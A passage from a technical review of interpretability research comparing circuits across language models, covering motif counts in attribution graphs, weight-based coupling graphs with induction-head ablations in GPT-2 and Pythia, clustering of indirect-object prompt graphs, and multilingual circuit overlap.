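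They also built graphs of the 100 capital prompts with Gemma's raw neurons as nodes. The same procedure grouped 60% of transcoder features but only 22% of neurons. On a prompt about Burlington, the transcoder graph had a "Vermont" group and the neuron graph did not. A graph can therefore lack a middle step because of the choice of nodes, even when the model, the prompt and the grouping procedure are the same.

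Comparisons between models have mostly avoided the matching problem. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) computes feature graphs for Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, each with its own transcoders. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) draws one graph of the difference between a base model and a version of it trained for reasoning. The graph's features represent only what the training changed, and they interact through the base model. The method needs no matching, but it requires two models that share most of their computation, and the graph leaves out the shared part.

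### Counting patterns of three nodes

Another method compares only how the features are connected, ignoring what they mean. Lin and colleagues describe a tool by Michael J. Kenney that does this with network motifs, a technique from systems biology. In 2026, Kenney applied it to 99 attribution graphs hosted on the website Neuronpedia. The graphs had 24 to 433 nodes and covered tasks from arithmetic to safety.

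Kenney counted how often each of the 16 possible patterns of directed edges among three nodes appeared in every graph. He compared these counts with those in 1,000 random rewirings that kept each node's number of incoming and outgoing edges. A pattern's Z-score is the number of standard deviations between its count and the average across the rewirings. Larger graphs have larger Z-scores, so Kenney scaled each graph's 16 Z-scores to a vector of length one.

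The most overrepresented pattern was the feed-forward loop, in which A feeds B and both feed C. The Dallas graph contains one, because "Dallas" promotes "Austin" both directly and through "Texas". For each of the 99 prompts, the loop was more common than in the random graphs, with an average Z-score of 25.7. Simple chains were overrepresented in 97% of graphs.

The reported results imply that some edges in the random graphs pointed upstream, although Kenney describes them all as pointing downstream. Edges that only point downstream cannot form cycles or two-way connections, yet the study reports significantly more of both in the random graphs than in the real ones. The comparison probably overstates the excess of feed-forward loops, because in a graph without cycles, any three nodes that are all connected to each other must form such a loop. Part of the result may just reflect that information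 in a transformer flows in one direction.

The same problem affects comparisons between graphs. Ten of the 16 patterns contain a cycle or a two-way connection, so every attribution graph lacks them. These shared deficits make any two profiles look alike. The average profiles for different tasks had cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.998, and no pair of tasks was more similar than random groupings of the graphs. Individual patterns varied in strength between tasks, but the task labels were coarse.

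Kenney compared models on only one prompt, traced in Claude Haiku, Gemma-2 2B and Qwen3-4B. The similarities between their graphs ranged from 0.86 to 0.91. Changing the pruning threshold on a single graph gave similarities from 0.84 to 0.99, so pruning alone can produce differences as large as those between the three models.

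## A graph read from the weights alone

Wang's graph depends only on a model's weights, whereas the graphs in the previous sections all come from running a model on text. Each trained model therefore has exactly one such graph. It covers attention heads, individual MLP neurons, the token and position embeddings, and the final matrix that produces the logits. GPT-2 small has about 630 million pairs in which one of these components could feed another, and scoring them all took 15 seconds on a consumer graphics card. Pythia-6.9B has 134 billion pairs, and scoring them took 11 minutes.

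### The coupling coefficient

Merullo and colleagues used the composition score of Elhage and colleagues to find channels between particular heads. Wang applies it to every pair of components and calls the result the coupling coefficient:

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ × ‖W‖)

W is the matrix through which the upstream component writes, and R is the matrix through which the downstream component reads. For an upstream head, W is the product of its value and output matrices. For a downstream head, R depends on the route: the QK matrix for keys, its transpose for queries, and the product of the value and output matrices for values, so each pair of heads has three scores. A neuron reads along one direction and writes along one direction, so C for two neurons is the absolute cosine of the angle between the upstream neuron's write direction and the downstream neuron's read direction.

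For larger matrices, C combines many such angles. Singular value decomposition splits R into read directions and W into write directions, each with its own strength. Then

C² = sum over k and l of pₖ × qₗ × cos²θₖₗ

where pₖ is the share of the reader's squared strength along its k-th direction, qₗ is the share of the writer's squared strength along its l-th direction, and θₖₗ is the angle between the two directions. The shares on each side add up to one, so C² is a weighted average of squared cosines.

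Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions, and a reader had 90% of its squared strength along the horizontal direction and 10% along the vertical. If a writer's shares were 80% and 20%, C² would be 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If the writer's shares were swapped, C² would be 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. The reader and writer use the same two directions in both cases, but C is high only when their strengths are concentrated in the same one.

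Even unrelated components have some overlap. In a stream with d dimensions, a vector's squared cosines with d perpendicular axes add up to one, so its expected squared cosine with a random direction is 1/d. The chance level for C², its expected value for unrelated components, is also 1/d, whatever the strengths. GPT-2 small has a d of 768, which gives a C of about 0.036. In the two-dimensional example the chance level for C² is 0.5, so the first pair is above chance and the second is below it.

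How much C² varies around 1/d depends on how concentrated the strengths are. Wang derives the exact standard deviation for randomly rotated directions and uses it to compute a standard score:

z = (C² − 1/d) / standard deviation of C²

Wang calls pairs with a z of at least 2 "super-coupled" and pairs with a z of −2 or less "avoidant". On the key route, 55% of GPT-2 small's head pairs are super-coupled and 34% are avoidant.

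These shares are so large partly because the random variation is tiny. For the connection from head (4,7) to head (8,10), a C of zero, meaning perfectly perpendicular directions, would give a z of −36. One standard deviation of C² is therefore only 1/36 of its chance level, and this pair would count as super-coupled if its C² were 6% above chance. Its actual z of 15.7 reflects a small difference in C, 0.043 compared with 0.036 at chance.

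### The head graph of GPT-2

Keeping every edge with a z of at least 2 would keep nearly half of the candidates. Wang instead looks for pairs that are unusual even among trained pairs of the same kind. There are 28,512 candidate edges between heads, three for each of 9,504 pairs. The selection works as follows:

1. Group the candidates by route (query, key or value) and by the number of layers between the two heads.
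2. Measure how far each C lies above the median of its group, in units of a standard deviation estimated so that a few extreme pairs barely affect it.
3. Convert these distances to p-values and sort the p-values for each route from smallest to largest.
4. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k / m, where m is the number of candidates on that route, and keep the first k edges.

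The last two steps are the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which aims to keep false discoveries to an average of 5% of the selected edges. A false discovery here is an edge between two heads that are no more strongly coupled than is typical for their kind, whether or not the model uses the edge.

This left 1,051 edges, or 3.7% of the candidates. Wang then divided the graph into communities with the Louvain algorithm, which looks for groups of nodes with more links among themselves than expected by chance. It found five communities of 19 to 38 heads, each spanning at least eight of GPT-2's twelve layers. Nine of ten runs with different random seeds gave five communities, and the other gave six.

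Linked heads were a median of five layers apart, compared with four for all eligible pairs. The share of pairs with a link rose from 6% for adjacent layers to 12.5% for layers eleven apart. The selection compares each pair only with others at the same distance, so this rise means that exceptional pairs are more common at long distances, not that distant heads are more strongly coupled on average.

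The graph also contained the known induction circuit, although Wang had not searched for it. In all ten runs, one community contained the five heads that behave most like induction heads on repeated random text. The name-movers (9,6) and (9,9) were always in the same community, which never included (10,0). The previous-token head (4,11) had the strongest key-side coupling to each of the five induction heads. Merullo and colleagues had found no narrow channel between (4,11) and one of those five, (5,5). The two results are compatible because C sums overlap across all directions, so a broad connection can score highly without a dominant component.

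### A rival measure of alignment

In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) object that the composition score depends too heavily on a few strong directions and changes with how researchers preprocess the weights. Their projection kernel does not depend on these strengths. It is the sum of the squared cosines of the angles between the best-matching directions in the two heads' subspaces. In the two-dimensional example, it would be 2, the maximum, for both pairs.

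Across all of GPT-2's head pairs, the two measures gave similar rankings, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlations were only −0.25 to 0.19. Selecting pairs this way lowers the correlation between any two measures, but only the top pairs become edges, so the choice of measure strongly affects which edges the graph contains.

Yamagiwa and colleagues found that the projection kernel identified heads with known roles in the indirect object task better than the composition score did, with an average precision-recall score of 0.395 compared with 0.265. A random ranking would score about 0.25, because 36 of the 144 heads counted as correct. The projection kernel also did better in BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B. The strongest edges under the composition score often joined widely separated layers, so the measure may partly explain why edges in Wang's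 graph span many layers, even though the selection compares pairs at equal distances.

### Removing the induction community

Wang tested whether the community containing the induction heads matters for copying by giving GPT-2 small a sequence of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The first half is unpredictable, but a model that can copy should predict the second half well. GPT-2's average loss fell from 12.6 nats in the first half to 0.2 in the second (a nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). The difference, 12.4 nats, is the induction gain.

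Replacing the outputs of the community's 30 heads with their averages removed 94.7% of this gain. Five random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed a median of 1.9% and at most 4.9%.

Some of this effect was predictable, because removing the five induction heads alone eliminated 60.8% of the gain. Removing the community's other 25 heads is a better test of the community, and this eliminated 72.9%, compared with at most 3.5% for matched random sets. Among those 25, removing only (4,11) eliminated 1.9%, and removing only the other 24 eliminated 13.5%. Most of the loss therefore occurred only when all 25 were removed together, which suggests that (4,11) and the other 24 can substitute for one another. Wang did not remove the other four communities, so copying may depend on some of them too.

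The table gives the results for six models. GPT-2 small's controls differ slightly from those above because Wang drew new random sets.

| Model | Heads in the community | Gain removed | Random heads, same layers | Random heads outside the community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
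| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 25 of 144 | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

Figures above 100% mean that the model predicted the copy worse than the original. The evidence is clearest for the two smaller GPT-2 models. In GPT-Neo, removing random heads did almost as much damage, so the result is uninformative. In Pythia-2.8B, the community takes up more than half of many layers, and half of the heads in the same-layer controls came from the community itself, so only the last column gives a fair comparison.

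### Comparing seven models

Head (9,9) in GPT-2 does not correspond to head (9,9) in Pythia, so Wang compares whole populations of edges. Each cell gives the share of head pairs that are super-coupled, then the share that are avoidant.

| Model | Key route | Query route | Value route |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 55% / 34% | 61% / 27% | 25% / 65% |
| GPT-2 medium | 54% / 28% | 62% / 20% | 25% / 58% |
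| GPT-2 large | 63% / 23% | 70% / 15% | 32% / 51% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 40% / 39% | 48% / 33% | 24% / 57% |
| Pythia-160M | 50% / 27% | 65% / 16% | 21% / 63% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 55% / 14% | 52% / 12% | 27% / 50% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 84% / 4% | 50% / 10% | 31% / 50% |

In every model, avoidant pairs outnumber super-coupled ones on the value route, and the reverse is true on the other two routes. Wang leaves the reason open. The exact shares are harder to compare across models because random variation in C² tends to be smaller when heads have more dimensions, so the same percentage above chance gives a higher z. Pythia-6.9B's heads have 128 dimensions and Pythia-2.8B's have 80, which may explain part of the gap between them on the key route.

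Saved copies from Pythia's training show when these patterns arise. At the start, only 2 to 3% of pairs were beyond a z of 2 in either direction, as expected by chance. After 1,000 steps, 61% of Pythia-160M's pairs on the key route and 73% on the query route were super-coupled, and none were avoidant. Avoidance on these routes appeared between steps 1,000 and 4,000. Super-coupling also appeared before avoidance in Pythia-2.8B.

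Wang also used the weights to look for directions in the residual stream that the whole model needs for copying. The method adds up how strongly each direction couples to all the attention and embedding matrices and takes the ten perpendicular directions with the highest totals. Since induction depends on position, it then selects the two with the most positional information relative to token information. Wang then removed each token's component along those two directions before every layer and before the final matrix.

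Pythia has no position embeddings, so Wang estimated its position directions by running the model on random tokens. The method therefore does not rely on the weights alone for the three Pythia models. The table compares this method with removing the two directions along which the model's activations vary most on ordinary text. Figures in brackets are increases in loss on ordinary text, in nats.

| Model | Directions chosen from coupling | Directions of greatest variation |
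|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3% (+1.6) | 87.4% (+7.0) |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5% (+3.4) | 88.5% (+7.7) |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8% (+1.3) | 86.6% (+3.4) |
| Pythia-160M | 95.8% (+8.1) | 42.0% (+3.8) |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9% (+9.7) | 78.0% (+7.2) |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5% (+8.6) | 84.5% (+8.2) |

Removing two random directions eliminated at most 3% of the gain in these models but 60 to 98% in GPT-Neo, so Wang excluded GPT-Neo.

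The model families have similar percentages in the first column but differ greatly in how much ordinary text prediction suffered. In the GPT-2 models, the chosen directions did much less harm to it than the directions of greatest variation did. In the Pythia models, the chosen directions raised the loss by 8 to 10 nats. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats, so these models could barely predict text, and their failure to copy is not evidence that the directions have a special role in induction. Even a selective effect in all six models would not show that they copy in the same way, because different methods of copying could all need information about position.

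### Channels a model does not use

Wang describes the map as showing "potential connectivity, not traffic". C accounts for how strongly a head can write along a direction, but not for whether any text makes it do so. It also discards signs, so a connection that raises a head's attention looks the same as one that lowers it. The graph is identical for every prompt, so it cannot show when a model uses different strategies on two prompts. Two models with different graphs might still use equivalent routes on a given task.

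Some evidence suggests that strong connections are active. GPT-2 small has 2,066 pairs of neurons whose write and read directions have an absolute cosine of at least 0.5, whereas random directions would probably not produce any pair above 0.23. On ordinary text, the activations of these pairs had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. However, a correlation doesn't establish that one neuron affects the other, and strong coupling can be irrelevant to a task, as with the unused channel from (8,3) to (9,9) in the indirect object task.

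In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) tested this directly in a one-layer transformer. They rewrote the model as about 331 million weights connecting tokens, positions, learned features and logits, and measured how individual weights affected its predictions. The token "IN" had its largest direct weight to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever that weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. Such interference weights arise because the model passes thousands of connections through a residual stream of only 256 dimensions, which creates unwanted overlaps.

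In another case, a feature that responds to new lines in computer code had its largest positive weights from position embeddings. Information about position also reaches the feature through attention and almost exactly cancels this direct contribution. A graph that showed only one of these routes would be badly misleading, because it would suggest that the feature depends on position. Large weights are sometimes a good guide, though. A feature for Chinese text had its largest weights to parts of Chinese characters, and these did improve predictions.

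Both helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size across the model. Turner and colleagues could remove the 70% of weights with the least effect on the output and degrade the model by only about 0.01 nats, but finding those weights required running the model on about 537 million tokens. The percentages may not apply to connections between heads in larger models. Still, avoiding interference was the original reason Anthropic's researchers traced attribution graphs for single prompts rather than reading circuits from the weights.

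### Groups of heads that are active together

*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) groups heads by their activity on text and then tests the groups by ablation. For each of 2,000 texts, the method records the largest attention weight each head gives to any token and marks the head as "focused" if that weight exceeds the head's own median. It then measures how well the other heads' states predict each head's state, and clusters heads that predict one another. The search also uses labels for known types of head, which help to choose the number of clusters and which cluster to test.

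The test sets the chosen heads' outputs to zero and compares the damage with that from zeroing five random groups of the same number of heads. In the synthetic task, the model should copy an earlier pattern in a sequence.

| Model and text | Heads removed | Change in loss | Average change for random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, synthetic | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 |
| Pythia 1B, synthetic | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 |
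| OLMo 1B, ordinary text | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 |
| Pythia 1B, ordinary text | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B, ordinary text | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 |

Xu counts the first four as successes, but the second only as a weak one. The clearest is OLMo on ordinary text, where removing the group reduced accuracy from 28% to 10%. On the synthetic task, OLMo was right only 1% of the time before the removal, so that experiment shows little about how it copies.

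For Pythia on ordinary text, accuracy fell from 28% to 21% and the correct token's logit fell by 3, but the loss hardly changed. Xu suggests that later layers partly compensated. The fall in the logit is weak evidence by itself, because lowering every token's logit by the same amount would not change the probabilities.

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of the 64 MLP blocks in a layer. Clusters from all the texts together were unrelated to the known types of head. Xu then split the texts into four sets by their routing. In one set, the clusters matched the known types better than in any of ten random splits of the texts. But removing the best group improved the model's predictions on those texts, and even more on the others (the table shows only the first result). Heads can therefore form a statistically real group without forming a circuit that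 helps the model. Xu tested only one mixture-of-experts model, and notes that setting outputs to zero might affect such models differently from gentler methods, such as replacing the outputs with averages, as Wang did.

The groups also changed with the text. In the same model, groups from synthetic text and groups from ordinary text had agreement scores of only 0.00 to 0.15, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means identical groups. Wang's communities cannot change with the text, but nobody has compared the two kinds of group in the same model.

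Xu also tested heads at earlier points in training. In Pythia 1B at step 512, the heads that attend to the previous token already attended to it strongly, yet removing them did not harm predictions. In OLMo 1B at step 1,000, the heads that would later attend to the first token were not yet doing so, but removing them reduced accuracy far more than removing random heads. So a head's attention pattern and its usefulness can develop at different times. Similarly, we cannot tell from the early coupling in Wang's training data when the model began to use those connections.

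## Clusters of prompt graphs in GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma

A graph summed over many prompts can't show whether the prompts share one set of routes or fall into groups with different ones. Franco and colleagues looked for such groups in 3,000 indirect object prompts, with 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders. The wordings vary the opening ("Then", "While", "After the lunch"), the event and the ending. One person gives the other an object in some wordings and "it" in others, and in two wordings the friends argue and one says something to the other. The researchers ran the prompts through GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. They used ACC++ to trace a separate graph for each prompt where a model gave the right name. They then grouped each model's graphs by similarity, without giving the grouping algorithm any information about the prompts' wording or name order.

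### From graphs to sets

Two graphs are easiest to compare as sets, and there are three ways to define the elements. The numbers below are for GPT-2 small.

| Elements of the set | Possible elements | What makes two graphs differ |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes (attention heads and MLP blocks) | 156 | Different components take part |
| Edges | 10,296 | Different pairs of components communicate |
| Pairs of an edge and a singular direction | 658,944 | The signals run along different directions |

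The sets leave out token positions, so prompts of different lengths can be compared, and a head that acts at several tokens counts once. A head can receive signals from the 12 heads and one MLP block of every earlier layer, so each head in layer ℓ, counting from zero, has 13ℓ possible senders. With 12 heads in each layer, there are 12 × 13 × (0 + 1 + … + 11) = 10,296 possible edges. Each head reads along 64 singular directions, so there are 64 times as many pairs of an edge and a direction.

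Even the most fine-grained sets omit a signal's strength and sign. If an upstream component writes along a direction on one prompt and in the opposite direction on another, the sets for both prompts contain the same pair.

### Distance, clusters and representatives

The distance between two graphs is the Jaccard distance between their sets, G and H:

distance(G, H) = 1 − (number of shared elements) / (number of elements in either)

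If two graphs have 150 edges each and share 90, together they contain 150 + 150 − 90 = 210 different edges, so their distance is 1 − 90/210 = 0.57. The distance ranges from 0 for identical graphs to 1 for graphs that share no edges.

The same distance can mean different things for nodes and edges. Two random sets of 92 nodes, the average size reported for GPT-2's graphs, would share about 54 of the 156 possible nodes and be about 0.58 apart. Two random sets of 150 edges would share about two edges and be about 0.99 apart. A distance of 0.57 therefore means strong overlap between edge sets but roughly chance overlap between node sets.

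The distance also depends on the graphs' sizes. If one graph has 100 edges and another has the same 100 plus 100 more, the distance between them is 0.5.

Franco and colleagues group the graphs using average-linkage clustering. Every graph starts as its own cluster, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two clusters with the smallest average distance between their members. For example, suppose graphs P and Q are 0.3 apart, R and S are 0.4 apart, and the four distances between the two pairs are 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8. The algorithm first merges P with Q at 0.3, then R with S at 0.4, and then the two pairs at their average distance of 0.7. Cutting the resulting tree at a chosen height gives the final clusters, which at a height of 0.5 are {P, Q} and {R, S}.

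The algorithm produces a tree for any data, including random graphs, and the number of clusters depends on where the researchers cut the tree. The clusters are evidence of real structure only if they match something the algorithm was not given, such as name order.

Each cluster's representative is the graph with the smallest average distance to the others in the cluster. Unlike a summed graph, it comes from a single run of the model, so all its edges occurred together. However, it reflects the names, objects and wording of one prompt.

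*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) also clusters graphs of single examples by Jaccard distance, after keeping only the edges that carry 99% of the total attribution. Cosine and Euclidean distances on the raw attributions gave worse silhouette scores, which measure how much closer items are to their own cluster than to the nearest other one. Jaccard distance may have scored better partly because the weak edges were removed, while the other two distances included them. A good silhouette score shows that the clusters are well separated, but the model may still compute the answer the same way in all of them.

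### Three models, three groupings

With edge and direction pairs as elements, GPT-2's graphs split cleanly by name order into an ABBA cluster and a BABA cluster, with no clear grouping by wording inside either. Pythia's graphs formed many smaller clusters that mostly followed the wording, with little sign of a consistent split by name order. Gemma's graphs tended somewhat to separate by name order, but the boundary was blurred and several clusters mixed both orders and wordings. Franco and colleagues suggest that Gemma responds to finer details of the prompt than name order or wording.

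Edge sets gave sharper clusters than node sets, which overlapped considerably between wordings. Adding the directions made the clusters sharper still. Different prompts thus involve many of the same heads and MLP blocks, but the connections between these components, and what those connections carry, vary more.

The comparison between models uses these groupings because heads, edges and singular directions in one model have no counterparts in another. Every model receives the same prompts, so we can compare which prompts each model processes similarly without matching the models' parts.

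Clusters can be cleanly separated without being far apart. In the February 2026 version of the paper, Franco and colleagues divide the average distance between graphs from the same template by the average distance over all pairs of graphs. A value of 1 means that prompts from the same template are, on average, no more alike than prompts overall.

| Graphs compared | GPT-2 small | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2 2B |
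|---|---|---|---|
| Both ABBA | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Both BABA | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Same wording, average of 15 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Same wording, range | 0.85 to 0.99 | 0.78 to 0.92 | 0.94 to 0.99 |

In GPT-2, two graphs with the same name order are on average only 2 to 4% closer than two graphs picked at random. Average linkage can still detect this small but consistent difference because it averages over very many pairs. But most of the variation in GPT-2's graphs is within each of the two clusters.

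By these averages, wording also matters at least as much as name order in GPT-2, though this is hard to see from its tree. The three lowest values, 0.85, 0.86 and 0.89, belong to the three wordings in which one person gives "it" to the other. The averages for Pythia and Gemma agree better with their trees. In Pythia, graphs that share a wording are considerably closer than graphs that share a name order, and in Gemma neither wording nor name order makes much difference.

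Other methods also find similarly small gaps. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares circuits found for inputs in different frequency bands, in five models. The circuits had 400 to 3,600 edges, and those from the same band shared only 8 to 55 more edges than those from different bands. That gap was 0.51 to 1.56 times the standard deviation of the similarity between repeated draws. Circuits that differ in this way may still carry out the same computation (a later section covers the evidence).

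### Could the tracing produce the difference between models?

Pythia's rotary position encoding affects the comparison because it can change the recorded directions when a token moves, which doesn't happen in GPT-2. Changing the wording moves the names to new positions, so in Pythia it could alter the recorded directions even if the heads did the same work. Swapping the names would alter them much less if both have the same number of tokens, because the sentence then stays the same length.

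This could explain some of Pythia's grouping by wording, but probably not all of it, because the clusters were already sharper with edges than with nodes before directions were added. One could check this by measuring how strongly wording and name order separate Pythia's graphs with edges alone, or by comparing only wordings that put the names at the same positions.

The threshold for tracing, *k* divided by the number of available tokens, is also lower in longer prompts, so their graphs can include weaker attention. This applies to all three models, so it can't explain why GPT-2 and Pythia group differently, but it would make any model look somewhat more sensitive to wording than it is. The sets of prompts also differ slightly between models, because each model's graphs cover only the prompts it answered correctly.

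Settings can change a circuit greatly even when the model and task stay the same. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) gives an extreme case, with a different tracing method and several settings varied at once. Across 330 circuits for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, 464 edges appeared at least once, but only 7 appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. Franco and colleagues used one set of rules for all their English prompts, so the distances don't reflect differences in settings. It would still be useful to know whether the clusters stay the same with a *k* of 1.5.

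### Opposed signals at head (9,9)

Franco and colleagues compared the representatives of GPT-2's two clusters to see what separates the clusters. The ABBA prompt was "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", and the BABA prompt was "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to".

For every attention head in each graph, they added up the destination signals it receives and scaled the sum to length one. They did the same with the source signals. The cosine similarity between a head's sums in two graphs shows whether it receives similar information in both. It is 1 if the sums point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Unlike the set distance, it accounts for sign.

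Many heads received nearly the same signals in both graphs. Head (5,9), one of the induction heads, matched almost perfectly on both sides. The destination signals of (3,2) in the BABA graph also closely resembled those of a different head, (4,7), in the ABBA graph, so these two heads may serve the same function in different sentences. The set distance counts such a substitution as a difference, just as it would if their functions were unrelated.

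The name-mover head (9,9) showed the reverse pattern, receiving different information in the two graphs. Its destination signals had a negative cosine similarity between the graphs, although they arrive at the same token, the final "to". Its source signals had a similarity near zero.

The automatic descriptions suggest what the signals mean. In the BABA sentence, the right answer, "Kelly", is the second of the two names. Four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair", and head (8,6) writes the same feature at the final "to". Head (9,9) matches the two signals, attends to "Kelly" and moves that name, rather than "Jack", to the output.

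In the ABBA sentence, the right answer is the first name, so this feature can't identify it. Head (9,9) relies instead on broader cues. One is described as "structural or sequence-completing token", and another as covering tokens that echo something earlier in a parallel structure. These descriptions are much vaguer than the BABA one, and it is hard to tell from them how the model selects Justin.

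The two graphs also share part of the mechanism that leads to the right name. In the ABBA graph, head (0,8) and MLP blocks 0, 1, 2, 7 and 8 mark "Justin" as a proper noun. The final "to" carries a matching signal, and the match increases attention from (9,9) and (10,0) to "Justin". The same five MLP blocks mark the name in the BABA graph, where the mark from MLP block 0 also helps direct the heads that write the "second item" signal. This agrees with the earlier finding that the source directions used most often by (9,9) separate names from other words.

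Franco and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 uses distinct mechanisms for the two name orders. The evidence for different signals is good, but earlier work suggests a simpler way to describe part of the difference. Merullo and colleagues found that moving the output of head (8,10) along a single line can switch which of the two names the name-mover avoids. The name to avoid comes first in BABA and second in ABBA. A model that always used this one channel would therefore send opposite signals in the two orders, and its graphs could still fall into two clusters, even though we might describe it as using one strategy with a two-valued variable.

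But a single channel does not seem to explain everything. If (9,9) used only one pair of singular directions, reversing the destination side would require reversing the source side too; otherwise the product would be negative and lower the score. The source signals would then be opposed, but they are nearly unrelated. The "second item" signal also has no obvious equivalent in the ABBA graph.

We need an intervention to decide between these descriptions. If the model has a separate mechanism for each order, removing the "second item" signal on many prompts of both orders should worsen performance on BABA prompts and leave it largely unchanged on ABBA prompts. If the signal is one end of a shared channel, we should be able to make (9,9) attend to the first name by reversing the signal in a BABA prompt, as Merullo and colleagues did with (8,10).

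The two representative prompts also differ in more than name order, since one is a single sentence beginning with "While" and the other is two sentences beginning with "Then". Comparing an ABBA and a BABA prompt with the same wording would remove this difference. It is also uncertain how much (9,9) contributes to the clusters. Franco and colleagues regard its signals as the critical difference behind the split, but edges into (9,9) make up only part of each graph. Recomputing the clusters without those edges would show whether the split depends on them.

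### A repeated "to" in Pythia

For Pythia, the representative graphs of two wordings are very similar. The wordings differ mainly in whether the two people "were working at" a place or "were commuting to" it. In both graphs, head (4,5) responds to the repeated name. In the "commuting" graph, it also acts at the final "to", where it attends from that token to itself. Its output then passes through head (6,5) to later heads.

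The "commuting" sentence contains "to" twice, before the place and at the end. Franco and colleagues infer that (4,5) marks the second "to" as the one that introduces a noun phrase, which lets the model place the missing name there. Here the graphs seem to differ only in one extra step that the sentence requires.

A node set would miss this difference because (4,5) is already in both graphs. Unless other heads appear with its second use, only the extra edges can separate the two prompts. The repeated "to" can also explain only a small part of Pythia's clustering. Ten of the 15 wordings contain "to" more than once and five contain it only at the end, so this step alone would divide the prompts into two groups rather than many.

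Other pairs of wordings in Pythia differ more. Two wordings are identical except that one ends with "give it to" and the other names the object again. Their representatives had closely matching signals, but in some places different heads received them. Between the "commuting" wording and one about an argument, the signals matched poorly even in heads with shared roles. Franco and colleagues take this as a sign of genuinely different circuits. Between two wordings about an argument that differ in little more than punctuation, the match was asymmetric.

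Gemma's comparisons were often lopsided too. When the researchers cut Gemma's tree to get two distant clusters and compared their representatives, the larger graph had counterparts for many of the smaller one's nodes, but much of the larger graph had no match in the smaller. Jaccard distance can't distinguish this from two graphs of equal size that represent different computations, so some of Gemma's clusters may separate large graphs from small ones. Measuring how much of each graph is contained in the other would show whether they do.

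### Four languages

In the multilingual experiment, Franco and colleagues traced 800 indirect object prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese in two models, Gemma-2 2B and the multilingual mGPT. They first confirmed that mGPT uses many of the same components in all four languages.

They then clustered the graphs by pairs of edges and directions. The mGPT graphs split first by name order, regardless of language, so some signals must be common to all four languages. Within each order, the graphs grouped by language, though Spanish and Portuguese mixed more than the others. The same components therefore seem to carry signals that are partly language-specific.

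The researchers tested whether these groups reflect how closely the languages are related. For each pair of languages, they matched prompts with the same name order and wording, then averaged the distances between the matched prompts' graphs. They compared these averages with two measures from URIEL+, a database of language properties: how much the grammars differ and how far apart the languages are in the family tree.

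| Correlation of graph distance with | mGPT | Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic distance | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Genetic distance | 0.88 | 0.84 |

These correlations are high, but four languages form only six pairs, which are not independent because each language appears in three of them. One standard test shuffles the language labels and counts how often the correlation is at least as high as the original. Four languages can be arranged in only 24 ways, so even a perfect correlation could not have a p-value below about 0.04.

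The choice of languages also weakens the result. Three of the pairs join English, a Germanic language, to a Romance language, and the other three join two Romance languages. If the models handled English differently, perhaps because they saw more of it in training, that alone would make graph distance correlate strongly with both measures. Results from a second model do little to rule this out, because the languages are the same. Franco and colleagues call the analysis suggestive, given the small number of pairs.

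Related languages also share vocabulary, and therefore tokens. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) examines this by intervening on models rather than comparing graphs. Mechanisms transferred better between similar languages, but language similarity was strongly correlated with token overlap. Transfer was still above the control level between languages with entirely different scripts, so shared tokens can't be the whole explanation. Adding a few languages with other scripts to the mGPT experiment would likewise help separate the effect of shared tokens from that of other similarities between languages.

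Accuracy is another possible confound, since a model may handle two languages similarly just because it is good at both. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) examined this for subject–verb agreement in 16 languages and found that languages with similar accuracy could still differ noticeably in how much their circuits overlapped. The overlap did not rise or fall steadily with model size.

### Shared heads in English and Chinese

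*The Same But Different* compares how a multilingual model, BLOOM-560M, processes English and Chinese, which share neither a script nor a language family. The researchers gave the model 50 indirect object prompts in each language and used Information Flow Routes to count how often each head made an important contribution. The counts for the two languages had a correlation of 0.72. In a control comparison between the English prompts and a different English task, putting verbs in the past tense, the correlation was 0.48. Path patching then showed that the important heads, such as S-inhibition heads and name-movers, had nearly the same roles in both languages.

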